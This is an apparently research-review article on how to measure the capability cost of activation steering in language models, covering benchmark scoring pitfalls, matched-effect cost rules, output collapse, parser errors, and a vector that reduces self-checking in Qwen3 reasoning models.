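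One edit could still change the answer, because the grader reads the letter probabilities at that same position. Write $h$ for the last token's activation at the steered layer and $z_k(h)$ for the score the model ends up giving to letter $k$. For a small push,

$$z_k(h+\alpha v) \approx z_k(h) + \alpha\, g_k^\top v$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of $z_k$, the direction in which a change to $h$ raises that letter's score fastest. The model switches from A to B only if

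$$\alpha\,(g_B - g_A)^\top v \;>\; z_A(h) - z_B(h)$$

If steering raises the scores of all four answer letters equally, it does not change which one the model picks. There is no obvious reason for a sentiment vector to favour B over A, so its effect on the difference between their scores will usually be small. The layers after the edit also still use information about the question from earlier tokens, which steering has not changed.

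This approximation breaks down for large pushes, so it does not guarantee a flat score. Bhandari and Wade tested this and found that MMLU accuracy was flat across the full range of strengths. When they then added the vector at every token of the prompt, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36 (chance is 0.25).

Without the second run, the flat score could mean that the vector was harmless or that MMLU is insensitive to damage. The fall to 0.36 shows that the vector could do damage and that MMLU could detect it, so the flat score must have come from editing only one position. But the fall doesn't estimate how much steering reduces capability in normal use, because steering every token also disrupts the model's processing of the question, which steering only the newest token mostly doesn't affect.

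*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) scores MMLU the same way, on 2,000 sampled questions, to check whether steering a model's moral judgements affects its general capability. This scoring method is deterministic and easy to reproduce, but readers can't interpret an unchanged score without knowing which tokens the steering edited.

### Flat scores in two other studies

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* reports a similar contrast for its baseline method, SPARE, whose output collapsed when it edited all tokens. SPARE edits many sparse-autoencoder features at once to make a model rely on a supplied document over its own memory. The table gives SPARE's accuracy in percent, with features chosen on one of the study's two datasets.

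| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, last prompt token steered | MMLU, all tokens steered | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, last prompt token steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4 | 64.3 | 30.1 | 40.9 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.6 | 68.9 | 23.0 | 62.6 | 53.0 |

Steering only the last prompt token changed the MMLU score by less than a point, while steering all tokens lowered it to about the level of guessing. Steering all tokens does not always cause such a large drop, since the new method in the same paper, which edits only 8 to 15 features, still scored between 60% and 67%.

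On GSM8K, the steering also acted only on the last token of the prompt, yet accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. The losses on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B are larger than chance would explain, even if we treat the steered and unsteered scores as independent, which exaggerates the noise. The number of edited positions therefore cannot fully explain the results. In written reasoning, one edit can change the first few words, and everything after that builds on them. Arithmetic may also be easier to disrupt than the recall of facts, and we cannot separate the two explanations with these numbers.

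Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found a flat MMLU score for a different reason. They tried to reduce social bias by changing how far each activation points along a bias direction $\hat v$ of length one:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\langle h,\hat v\rangle\,\hat v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ deletes the component along $\hat v$, $\alpha = 2$ reverses it, and $\alpha = 8$ reverses it and makes it seven times as large. They applied the change at every position, so each MMLU question involved many edits. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that actually come next.

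On Qwen2.5-7B, the MMLU score stayed flat up to $\alpha = 2$, while perplexity rose by 30%. At $\alpha = 8$, perplexity was almost five times its original value and MMLU had fallen from 0.545 to 0.318. In a separate comparison on the same model, perplexity rose from 11.6 to 22.6 by $\alpha = 4$, while MMLU fell by two points.

The MMLU sample had only 400 questions, so a two-point loss is eight questions. If 10% of answers flip, the 95% interval is about ±3.1 points, so a test of this size can easily miss a loss that small. A multiple-choice score also stays the same when the correct letter loses probability but remains ahead of the other three. Perplexity reflects any loss of probability at any token, so it is a sensitive warning sign. It is a poor measure of capability, though, because a model can get worse at predicting encyclopedia text without getting worse at arithmetic.

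### What short tests do well

A short test can still reveal serious damage when the intervention acts on every token. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion. Adding a fixed vector at every token lowered MMLU accuracy from 82.2% by about 13 points when steering toward honesty and about 7 when steering toward compassion. One of their gated methods lowered it by about 16 points. At the highest strengths of the compassion vector, accuracy fell below 25%. Steering affected MMLU scores more than scores on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, where a judge model grades written answers.

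Herbster and colleagues chose the steering strengths that produced those losses of 13 and 7 points partly because the text still read well. The honesty vector's coherence score was 89 out of 100, compared with 95 for a model with an honest system prompt and no steering. So the large loss on MMLU occurred at a strength that had passed a check on fluency. The MMLU test also applied the intervention much as an operator would, because it steered every token, which was the version that worked. On a 100-point scale, the fixed vector raised honesty from 24 to 75 when applied to all tokens, but only to 38 when applied to the response alone.

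Used this way, MMLU can also show how damage grows with steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that MMLU accuracy fell as the strength of a steering vector for the concept "evil" increased.

Short tests also take little compute. The whole MMLU test takes 14,079 forward passes, fewer than Qwen3-32B needs to write its reasoning for a single problem from the 2025 AIME, because every token it writes takes one pass. An MMLU pass does more work, since it reads a whole question, but the hardware can process those tokens in parallel, while written tokens have to be generated one after another. Yang and colleagues accordingly collected 10,000 MMLU answers at each strength for most methods, but only 1,000 answers to MATH problems.

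Tests with more questions give narrower confidence intervals. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, the 95% interval for the capability cost is about ±0.5 points on the full MMLU test, ±1.7 on the full GSM8K test and ±11 on one year of AIME. No long-reasoning test comes near MMLU's precision with a reasonable amount of compute.

Running a short test first is therefore a sensible way to rule out settings that score badly. A good score is much weaker evidence, unless the developer has confirmed that the intervention can affect the test score. One way to check is to raise the strength until the model's free text becomes incoherent. If the multiple-choice score still hasn't changed at that point, it can't be used to judge lower strengths either.

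### Cost at a matched effect

In July 2026, Bhandari and Wade made GSM8K their main capability test after finding that the intervention did not change MMLU scores. They had fixed their design in advance, so they recorded the switch as a dated deviation from it. On GSM8K, the model writes out its reasoning for 200 questions per condition, and a 200-token answer receives about 200 edits instead of one.

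Citing the losses that Sprejer and colleagues had found, they measured the cost at a matched effect, $\mathrm{cap}(0) - \mathrm{cap}(\alpha^*)$. To find $\alpha^*$, they set a target for the effect $E$ and looked for the strength that reached it:

$$E(\alpha^*) = E(0) + f\,\big(E_{\text{ext}} - E(0)\big)$$

$E_{\text{ext}}$ is the measured effect farthest from the unsteered value, and $f$ is the target fraction of the shift from the unsteered value to $E_{\text{ext}}$. Doubling the stored vector's length halves $\alpha^*$ and leaves the capability cost unchanged, so the units of $\alpha$ no longer matter.

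With the length vector, Qwen's median output in one run grew from 203 tokens without steering to 258 at $\alpha = 40$, the highest strength at which outputs still reliably ended on their own. For $f = 0.5$, the target is $203 + 0.5 \times 55 = 230.5$ tokens, so $\alpha^*$ is 20 if length rises linearly with $\alpha$. Averaged over the uncompressed runs, Qwen answered 91.1% of the GSM8K questions correctly without steering and about 90.5% at $\alpha^*$, a drop of 0.6 percentage points.

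That is a very small loss, but the effect is small too, since half the achievable shift is only about 27 extra tokens. The formula matches interventions on a fraction of the shift each model can achieve rather than on the effect an operator wants. Within one model this hardly matters, because Bhandari and Wade took the target from the uncompressed version and applied it to the compressed ones. Someone choosing between two different methods should set the target in absolute terms, such as 20% longer answers.

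Their procedure also limits the capability loss it can report. It tries an effect level of $f = 0.5$ first, then 0.4 and 0.3, and accepts the first level at which the uncompressed model loses less than 10 points. If none qualifies, it drops the run. It dropped no sentiment runs, and the average losses for the three uncompressed models were between 2 and 5 points. But a minority of the Llama and Mistral runs fell back to 0.4 or 0.3, so they must have lost at least 10 points at 0.5. The fallback is acceptable for a study of compression, which needs a stable point of comparison, but it makes steering look somewhat less damaging than it would at a fixed effect level.

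Compressing the weights to 8 bits did not noticeably increase the capability loss from sentiment steering. Pooled over three models, the loss was 1.0 point smaller with 8-bit weights than with 16-bit weights. The 90% interval ran from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger, within the study's three-point margin. The 4-bit result was inconclusive.

Compression lowered the baseline score much more in one case. Without steering, Mistral scored 54.5% on GSM8K with 16-bit weights and 36.5% with 4-bit weights. Anyone who compared a steered 4-bit Mistral with the original 16-bit model would have blamed steering for an 18-point drop caused by compression.

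### When the outputs collapse

The matched-effect rule worked for sentiment but failed for length, because at high strengths the outputs failed to end normally. Bhandari and Wade measured length only on outputs that ended normally, and recorded zero when none did.

That zero caused the rule to set the wrong target. In the Qwen example, the longest useful outputs were 55 tokens above the unsteered length, but zero is 203 tokens below it. Because $E_{\text{ext}}$ is defined as the value farthest from the unsteered length, it was set to zero. The target was therefore $203 + 0.5 \times (0 - 203) = 101.5$ tokens, half the original length, even though the test was supposed to measure lengthening.

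The rule then drew a straight line between the lengths at the last strength with any normal outputs and the first with none, and estimated $\alpha^*$ as the point where that line passes 101.5. The model had not been writing answers of that length at either strength. The accuracy at $\alpha^*$ is also interpolated, between a model that may still be working and one that has failed completely. If accuracy fell from 90% to zero and $\alpha^*$ lay halfway between the two strengths, the apparent drop in accuracy would be 45 points.

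The results match this explanation. The mean capability cost was 0.080 where fewer than 5% of outputs had failed at the strengths on either side of the crossing, and 0.529 where at least 30% had failed on one side. A developer who reported 0.529 would be describing the point of collapse rather than the capability cost of steering at a strength anyone would use.

Bhandari and Wade repaired the rule by excluding any strength at which more than 10% of the outputs failed, then computing $E_{\text{ext}}$ and $\alpha^*$ from the rest. This censoring applies only to the length curve, not to the GSM8K scores, so it does not hide any damage.

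With this change, the estimated capability cost for the uncompressed models was between 0.6 and 2.3 points. Only 3 of the 20 uncompressed runs had given an acceptable crossing before the change, compared with 3 to 5 of the 5 runs for each model afterwards. The estimates for Llama remained unstable. They were 2.1 points for the uncompressed model and 23.1 for the 8-bit version, and they varied enormously between runs.

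These repaired figures are still rough. Bhandari and Wade had used the old rule to choose the strengths at which they tested GSM8K, so for Qwen and Gemma the nearest accuracy measurement was two to four steps away from the new $\alpha^*$. The 0.6-point accuracy drop for Qwen is therefore partly interpolated. They also measured length on only about ten prompts per strength. With ten prompts, one failure is within the 10% threshold and two are over it, so a single output can decide whether a strength counts.

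Shortening turned out to be a different problem. Lengthening was gradual until the outputs ran away, but shortening had almost no useful range:

| Model | Greatest shortening before collapse | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 30% | −6 |
| Mistral-7B | about 27% | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 15% | −25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | about 12% | −160 |

Above these strengths, the models abruptly began returning empty answers. One plausible reason is that a vector pointing toward terse text also raises the probability of the token that ends the output. This has little effect until that token becomes more likely than any first word of an answer, at which point the model writes nothing.

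No model reached even the lowest target level of shortening, so Bhandari and Wade had no matched-effect point for it and did not measure its capability cost. Someone who keeps increasing the strength could see answers get modestly shorter and then suddenly get no answers at all. Average length would suggest success until then, and the collapse would show up only in the failure rate. All four models are ordinary ones that answered in a few hundred tokens, so reasoning models may well behave differently.

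### Correct answers that the parser missed

GSM8K introduced another source of error, the parser, which is the program that finds the final number in the model's text. The first version could not read some answers that ended in a bare number. Bhandari and Wade corrected it and rescored all 45 sentiment runs, which changed the scores of 1,644 answers, all from wrong to right. If each run tested the unsteered model and five steering strengths on 200 questions, that is about 3% of the answers.

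A 3% error would cancel out of the capability cost if it affected steered and unsteered answers equally. But steering changes how a model writes, and may well change how it presents its answer. If steering made the model drop the phrase "the answer is" from 10 of 200 solutions, a parser that depends on the phrase would show a five-point loss even if every number was correct. Something similar happened in one Llama run, which appeared to lose at least 10 points at every target level but passed once the parser was corrected.

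A more lenient parser can make the opposite mistake by crediting a number that happens to come last in an unfinished solution. Bhandari and Wade guarded against this by reviewing all 1,644 changed items, with the model's text next to the correct answer. They could do this only because they had saved every output. Researchers who keep only the scores would have to run the models again to do the same check.

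### The limit of 512 tokens

The GSM8K test stops each answer at 512 tokens and marks it wrong if it has not reached a result. That limit is enough for ordinary models on school arithmetic, but it may be too low when a vector makes answers longer. The experiments on length allowed 2,048 tokens, and at high strengths the median output that ended normally reached 643 tokens for the 8-bit Mistral and 725 for the 4-bit Qwen. If the GSM8K solutions were as long, the limit would have cut off more than half of them, and some of the apparent loss of capability at those strengths could come from the limit.

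The limit also means that no answer received more than about 512 edits. This limit is half the one in SteerScope, which was already too short for a reasoning model.

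## A steering vector whose cost rose with problem difficulty

In November 2026, Vitenko published a test that allowed much longer reasoning. It used Qwen3 reasoning models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens on the harder problems. The steering method, VERS, reduces self-checking, the passages in which a model interrupts its solution to check for mistakes. On the smallest model, VERS lowered scores by 0.8 points on school arithmetic, 3 points on MATH-500 and 7 points on competition problems.

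### Building the vector

Vitenko made the steering vector by editing written descriptions of the model's activations, whereas most steering vectors come from comparing many texts that show a behaviour with many that do not. The method uses two additional models, both trained on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor turns such a description back into an activation. The last paragraph of the description predicts what the model will write next. The word "Wait" appeared in 44% of the descriptions taken just before a paragraph that opens with it, compared with 2% of those taken before an ordinary paragraph.

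Vitenko took one correct solution to a 2025 AIME problem and found the 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph opened with a doubt marker, such as "Wait" or "But". The verbalizer described the activation at each break, giving a text $e_i$. Vitenko then replaced the last paragraph of each text with a fixed one that predicts an ordinary next step, giving $e_i'$. With $R$ for the reconstructor, the vector is the average difference between the two rebuilt activations:

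$$\delta_i = R(e_i') - R(e_i), \qquad N = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i/\lVert\delta_i\rVert}{\big\lVert\sum_i \delta_i/\lVert\delta_i\rVert\big\rVert}$$

The divisions give every break equal weight and make $N$ one unit long. During generation, the activation at each paragraph break in the chain of thought becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, N$$

from the 256th token on. Paragraph breaks are only 3–5% of the tokens, so this edits far fewer positions than steering at every token.

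The reconstructor is not very accurate on this kind of text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, it scored 0.63 on web pages and chats but only 0.30 on reasoning. The vector works anyway. On MATH-500 it removed 89% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt. (The count covers English markers only, so it misses checks that the model makes without one, or in Chinese.)

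To steer each larger model, Vitenko fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to the larger model's on the same text, applied the map to $N$, and retuned the steering strength.

### The margin and the controls

Vitenko chose the strength and the starting point on 400 development questions. None of them appears in the MATH or competition tests, but 86 are also in the full GSM8K test. Following a rule also fixed in advance, Vitenko took the setting that used the fewest tokens among those with an estimated loss of at most two points. This setting saved 48.8% of tokens with an estimated loss of 0.4 points. For the harder tests, choosing on separate questions avoids the selection bias in the activation-capping results of Lu and colleagues.

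The rule favours aggressive settings, though, and almost all the development questions came from GSM8K. A strength tolerable on arithmetic may be too high for harder mathematics. In a later run on 400 MATH problems, halving the strength cut the loss from 3.1 points to 1.6, while the token saving fell only from 32.2% to 29.8%. So part of the loss on MATH probably comes from the choice of strength rather than the direction itself.

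The experiment had three controls besides the unsteered model. The first was a difference-of-means vector, computed from activations before "Wait" paragraphs and before ordinary ones. The second was a prompt with instructions to solve problems concisely and avoid repeating calculations. The third was a set of three random vectors with the same length and schedule as $N$. The table gives the results on MATH-500, where a negative loss is a gain.

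| Condition | Tokens saved | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS vector | 31.3% | 3.05 (1.70 to 4.40) |
| Difference-of-means vector | 20.1% | 1.45 (0.35 to 2.60) |
| Concision prompt | 23.9% | 1.75 (0.45 to 3.05) |
| Random vectors | −7.6% to −5.2% | −0.35 to 0.00 |

The random vectors made the solutions slightly longer but did not lower accuracy. Adding a vector with the same norm as the activation, dozens of times per solution, therefore does not always lower accuracy, and the loss in accuracy depends on the vector's direction.

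The prompt also reduced accuracy, by too much to attribute to chance, even though it doesn't alter the activations directly. Some of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from shorter reasoning, whatever method shortens it. For each percentage point of tokens saved, accuracy fell by about 0.07 points with the prompt and with the difference-of-means vector, and by about 0.10 points with the VERS vector. The intervals are so wide that this difference may be noise.

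### From arithmetic to competition problems

The hardest of the three test sets had 128 problems from AIME, AMC 2023 (which is easier than AIME) and HMMT (a university-run tournament). The 1.7B model attempted each of these problems eight times and each problem in the other two sets four times.

| Problems | Unsteered accuracy | Tokens saved | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (1,319) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 0.82 |
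| MATH-500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | 3.05 |
| Competition (128) | 50.0% | 14.1% | 7.0 |

Only the GSM8K result meets the two-point margin, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.42. The vector saved the fewest tokens where it reduced performance the most, so a developer cannot infer the loss from the amount of shortening.

The same pattern appears within MATH-500. From level 1, the easiest, to level 5, the losses were 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and 8.2 points. Level 5 has 134 of the 500 problems and accounts for about 72% of the total loss. The loss on the other 366 problems averaged about 1.2 points.

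The level 5 figure is uncertain, with an interval from 4.3 to 12.1 points, but even the lower end is more than twice the margin. A reported loss on MATH is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the mix of levels. SteerScope, for example, took all its MATH problems from level 1, where this vector caused no loss.

### The ceiling on the easier set

The three larger models lost between 3.2 and 5.6 points on the competition problems, but less than a point each when Vitenko tested all four sizes on 400 further MATH problems with the same mix of levels as MATH-500.

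The larger models already solved 98–99% of the 400 MATH problems, so a loss of capability would be hard to see in their scores. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If steering halves the odds, a model at 50% accuracy falls to 33%, but a model at 99% falls only to 98%. The table shows the change in odds alongside the measured losses.

| Model | MATH: unsteered accuracy | Loss | Fall in odds | Competition: unsteered accuracy | Loss | Fall in odds |
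|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 90.2% | 2.1 | 20% | 50.0% | 7.0 | 25% |
| 8B | 97.8% | 0.1 | 4% | 72.7% | 3.2 | 14% |
| 30B | 99.0% | 0.6 | 38% | 76.6% | 5.4 | 24% |
| 235B | 99.2% | 0.8 | 50% | 83.4% | 5.6 | 30% |

The 235B model's loss of 0.8 points doubled its error rate, from 0.8% to 1.6%. The odds of a correct answer on the MATH problems are very uncertain because they depend on a handful of wrong answers. For the 235B model, the interval for the loss runs from 0.2 to 1.4 points, which corresponds to a 20% to 64% fall in odds. So these results don't show whether steering hurt the large models more or less on MATH than on competition problems. But a loss "under one point" isn't reassuring when a loss of about one point is enough to double the model's error rate. Vitenko makes the same point about this set.

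With the same correction, the 1.7B model's odds of answering correctly fell by 9% on GSM8K, 28% on MATH-500 and 25% on the competition problems. Its accuracy dropped by 3 points on MATH-500 and 7 on the competition problems, but that difference could come entirely from a model at 50% accuracy having more answers near the borderline. This calculation is rough because it treats all the problems in a set as equally hard. The larger drop on MATH-500 than on GSM8K needs another explanation, since the unsteered model scored about the same on both.

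Larger models did not reliably lose fewer points on the competition problems. The 8B model lost 3.8 points less than the 1.7B model (interval 0.4 to 7.1), but when the two largest models are compared with the 1.7B model, the intervals include zero.

### SEAL, DEER and steering for shorter reasoning

Earlier papers on cutting a model's self-checking mostly reported that accuracy held steady or rose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used a vector with a similar purpose to Vitenko's. They sorted the paragraphs of a chain of thought into execution (carrying on with the solution), reflection (checking it) and transition (trying another approach). Their vector was the average activation for execution minus the average for the other two, and they added it at the end of each paragraph.

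Chen and colleagues' best result on the whole of MATH-500 was a gain of 11.0 points, for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and run with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. When they instead sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probability, with some restrictions, the gain shrank to 1.7 points. Sampling alone had raised the score without steering from 67.0% to 79.9%. Most of the 11-point gain therefore seems to come from fixing a problem that greedy decoding caused, perhaps the endless rechecking they describe. The greedy runs also included one small loss of 1.1 points (three problems out of 262), for the strongest model on the harder half of MATH-500.

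*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEER, which shortens reasoning without editing activations. When the model writes "Wait", DEER has it give a trial answer and ends the chain of thought if the model's average confidence in the answer's tokens exceeds a threshold. The first version of the paper reported reasoning 31–43% shorter and accuracy 1.7 to 5.7 points higher. The 2026 conference version covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks and reports accuracy gains of 0.3–5.0%.

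The early gains were measured with one greedy answer per question, and some of the tests were very small. A gain of 10 points on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. Without DEER, the smallest model scored 5.6% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test where guessing would give 25%. Many of its outputs presumably never reached a readable answer, and a method that ends the reasoning early can raise such a low score just by making the model answer.

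*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) reports that adding a vector at every token the model wrote shortened its reasoning by up to 67% while maintaining accuracy. The vector is the average difference in activations between concise solutions by GPT-4o and the model's own verbose ones. The tests covered only MATH-500 and GSM8K, where the unsteered models already scored between 88.6% and 96.5%. Vitenko's vector also did little damage across much of that range of unsteered accuracy.

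Azizi and colleagues' comparison with SEAL also mixes two setups. The accuracy and token counts they list for SEAL on one 7B model are identical to those in the SEAL paper, but their unsteered baseline on MATH-500 is 88.8%, while Chen and colleagues' was 85.8%. The same steered result therefore appears as a gain of 0.6 points in Azizi and colleagues' paper and 3.6 points in the SEAL paper.

Vitenko reran SEAL and DEER on Qwen3 with sampling and the longer token limit. The table shows tokens saved and points lost. An asterisk means that the interval for the loss on the competition problems includes zero.

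| Method | MATH (400), 1.7B | Competition, 1.7B | Competition, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | 32.2%, 3.1 | 14.1%, 7.0 | 11.1%, 3.2 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8%, 1.6 | 11.7%, 5.6 | not run |
| SEAL, default strength | 16.4%, 1.1 | 3.7%, 4.3 | 6.3%, 2.1* |
| DEER | 37.6%, 2.9 | 7.6%, 2.2* | 8.5%, 2.7 |

No method met the two-point margin on the competition problems at any model size. That includes the difference-of-means vector and a rule that stops the model from opening a paragraph with a word like "Wait". Every measured change was a loss. None of the four methods in the table met the margin on the 400 MATH problems either.

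A method can fail to meet the margin without losing more than two points. On the 8B model, the difference-of-means vector lost 2.4 points and its interval included zero, so the interval extended at least 2.4 points above the estimate. With an interval that wide, a harmless method with a measured loss of exactly zero would also have failed. The consistent losses are better evidence of harm than the failed margins, but all the methods were compared on the same problems against the same unsteered runs, so if those runs scored high by chance, every method would look worse.

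The reruns of rival methods deserve some suspicion because the inventor of VERS ran them, but the results don't favor VERS. DEER saved more tokens than full-strength VERS on the MATH problems at about the same loss, and VERS had the largest loss on the competition problems at both sizes. The reruns changed the model family, the decoding and the token limit all at once, so we can't tell which change made the earlier gains disappear.

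Separate evidence also counts against stopping after one confident answer. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, a 2026 paper that proposes a different stopping rule, tested this kind of early exit on MATH-500, two years of AIME and a set of olympiad problems, and found 44% accuracy, compared with 55% for full reasoning.

### Difficulty or length

Solutions get longer with difficulty even within MATH. In Chen and colleagues' data, correct answers grew from 1,534 tokens on the easiest problems to 3,323 on the hardest. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the length of the reasoning from activations recorded before it began, with a correlation of 0.84 for one model. So a loss that rises with difficulty also rises with length, and difficulty and length may not be separate causes.

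Suppose a solution has $k$ steps that depend on each other, and removing checks lets one more error survive at each step with probability $\delta$. The share of previously correct solutions that stay correct is

$$(1-\delta)^k \approx 1 - k\delta$$

for small $k\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1%, a 10-step solution fails 1% more often and a 100-step solution almost 10% more often. A problem with more dependent steps is both longer and harder, and no single step has become more fragile.

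The results on easy arithmetic and MATH-500 fit this account fairly well. With steering, the model lost 0.8% of its correct answers on the 997 GSM8K questions it reliably solved, where unsteered solutions averaged 1,813 tokens. On MATH-500 it lost 3.3%, at an average of 5,602 tokens. These losses are 0.4% and 0.6% per thousand tokens, which is no real difference given the intervals. The competition problems fit less well. The model lost 14% of its correct answers on them, which at 0.6% per thousand tokens would require solutions averaging 23,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B needs only 12,000 to 16,000 on AIME, and nearly a third of the set comes from the easier AMC. Difficulty may therefore increase the loss beyond what length explains, but with 128 problems the true loss could easily be a few points smaller.

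Difficulty predicts the loss poorly when measured by how often the model fails. The other 322 GSM8K questions include every question the model missed at least once in an earlier screening. The model solved only 63.3% of them, yet steering lowered accuracy by 0.16 points. The interval runs from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 2.3, which slightly exceeds the margin, so the result doesn't show that the loss is below it. Even a loss of 2.3 points would be well below the smallest loss in the interval for MATH level 5.

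The development questions point the same way. The model solved about 56% of them, not much more than on the competition set, and the estimated loss was 0.4 points, with an interval from a gain of 2.7 to a loss of 3.4. (That estimate is probably somewhat flattering, because Vitenko chose the setting on these questions. And 86 of them are also among the 322, so the two results are not fully independent.)

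A model may fail a school word problem because it misreads the question, and rechecking the arithmetic won't fix that. The concision prompt raised accuracy on the 322 questions by 2.6 points, so long deliberation may have hurt more than it helped there. On a level 5 problem, an early slip can make every later step wrong, so there are more errors for a check to catch. The steering vector's effect on accuracy may depend on how much checking improves the answers, which is hard to infer from either the failure rate or the token count.

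Vitenko tried to measure that work in 1,000 solutions to MATH problems of levels 3 to 5, by making the model answer just before and just after each of 43,539 passages of doubt. Only 1.8% of the passages turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.2% did the reverse. In most of the rest, the answer was either right both times or wrong both times.

On a separate set of level 4 and 5 problems, steering reduced these repairs from 0.74 to 0.12 per solution. The vector therefore removes useful checks along with useless ones. But accuracy on problems of this difficulty fell by only about three points, so in most cases the model must have reached the right answer some other way, unless a few solutions contained most of the repairs.

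Another experiment suggests that thinking remains useful after the answer seems settled. On 387 of the development questions, Vitenko let the model think until it had given the same answer four times in a row, then compared ways of continuing from the same text. When the model stopped thinking and wrote up its answer, it scored 3.9 points lower than with normal thinking. When it continued with the vector, it did 75% less further thinking and scored 0.3 points lower, with an interval from 2.7 points higher to 3.2 points lower. On these questions, the model could evidently get most of the benefit of the later thinking with far fewer tokens.

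More checking does not necessarily improve accuracy. When Vitenko reversed the vector at a quarter of full strength, doubt paragraphs on the development questions nearly doubled, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points, with zero well inside the interval. Sheng and colleagues had more success with a vector that separates hard questions from easy ones. Subtracting it shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, while adding a moderate amount raised scores on AIME 2024 by 1 to 6 points. They show only settings that worked, and they tested them on just 30 problems, so the gains may be partly luck.

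There are also signs of damage unrelated to missing checks. At full strength on the competition problems, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. When $\alpha$ was raised from its usual 1.5 to 2, the 235B model hit the token limit in 39% of its attempts. Vitenko considers the loss of useful checks a plausible cause of the drop in accuracy but does not claim to have separated it from these other effects.

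The random vectors did no measurable harm on MATH-500, where solutions averaged nearly 6,000 tokens. This is evidence against one version of the length explanation, in which every edit does a little harm whatever its direction. The competition results include no random vectors, so they could still do harm over longer outputs, although a direct test of the attention cache also found little sign of accumulation. Comparing the loss on long and short problems within the same MATH level would help test the length explanation, and would need no new runs if the existing outputs are still available.

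### Honesty, refusal and other directions

If the loss comes mainly from missing checks, there is little reason to expect the same loss from a vector for honesty or refusal. Vitenko's vector is designed to shorten deliberation, and the results with the concision prompt suggest that shorter deliberation lowers accuracy by itself. A vector that doesn't change the amount of checking would avoid that particular loss.

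It might have others. The fact that random vectors did no harm is weak evidence here, because a random direction mostly misses whatever the model uses. The side effects that Ong and colleagues found were mostly changes in how elaborate or terse the answers were, so an honesty vector could reproduce some of Vitenko's losses by accident.

Other tasks and models may respond differently. Vitenko tested only Qwen3 models on mathematics. When Chen and colleagues applied SEAL to a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using sampling on 400 programming problems, its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 56.3%. Without steering, the model failed about half the problems, and its solutions averaged 6,609 tokens, longer than Qwen3-1.7B's on MATH-500. So less checking can help even on long, hard tasks, at least in a model that checks too much.

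Researchers testing a new vector can easily count thinking tokens and doubt paragraphs on a few hundred hard problems. If both counts stay at their unsteered levels but accuracy still falls, missing checks are an unlikely cause, and the vector is probably disturbing the reasoning in some other way.

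## Whether damage accumulates over a long output

A steering vector may do too little harm to measure in a 200-token answer but still ruin a 20,000-token one if the harm accumulates. This could happen in three ways. Edits change the contents of the attention cache, which the model uses at every later token. An edit can lead the model to write a wrong step, which later steps then build on. The intervention can also make the model worse at catching mistakes, including those it would have made without steering.

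### How small errors compound

As in the earlier calculation with dependent steps, suppose a single wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ then solves a share $p^t$ of $t$-step problems. If steering lowers $p$ from 0.999 to 0.998, the loss at first grows with the number of steps:

| Steps | Success at 0.999 | Success at 0.998 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
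| 10 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 8.6 |
| 700 | 49.6% | 24.6% | 25.0 |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 11.7 |

The loss shrinks again on the longest problems because the unsteered model fails most of them too.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with success rate $s$:

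$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, $H$ is about 693 steps at a per-step accuracy of 0.999 and 346 at 0.998. Doubling a small error rate halves the length of task the model can manage, so a few extra errors greatly shorten the tasks a very reliable model can complete. In their tests, GPT-5 with thinking carried out more than 2,100 steps of a simple task in one reply. If it succeeded half the time at that length, their default threshold, it made about one error every 3,000 steps. An intervention that caused one more error every 3,000 steps would halve that length. On a ten-step problem, it would lower the success rate by about 0.3 percentage points, far too little for a short benchmark to detect.

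Models also correct some of their mistakes. If a step goes wrong with probability $e$ and the model later repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of a correct answer is

$$\big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^t$$

If a model makes errors in 0.1% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors, 99.0% of its 100-step solutions succeed. If steering lowers the repair rate to 50%, success falls to 95.1%, although the model makes no more errors than before. A fivefold rise in the error rate, with the repair rate unchanged, would cause the same drop.

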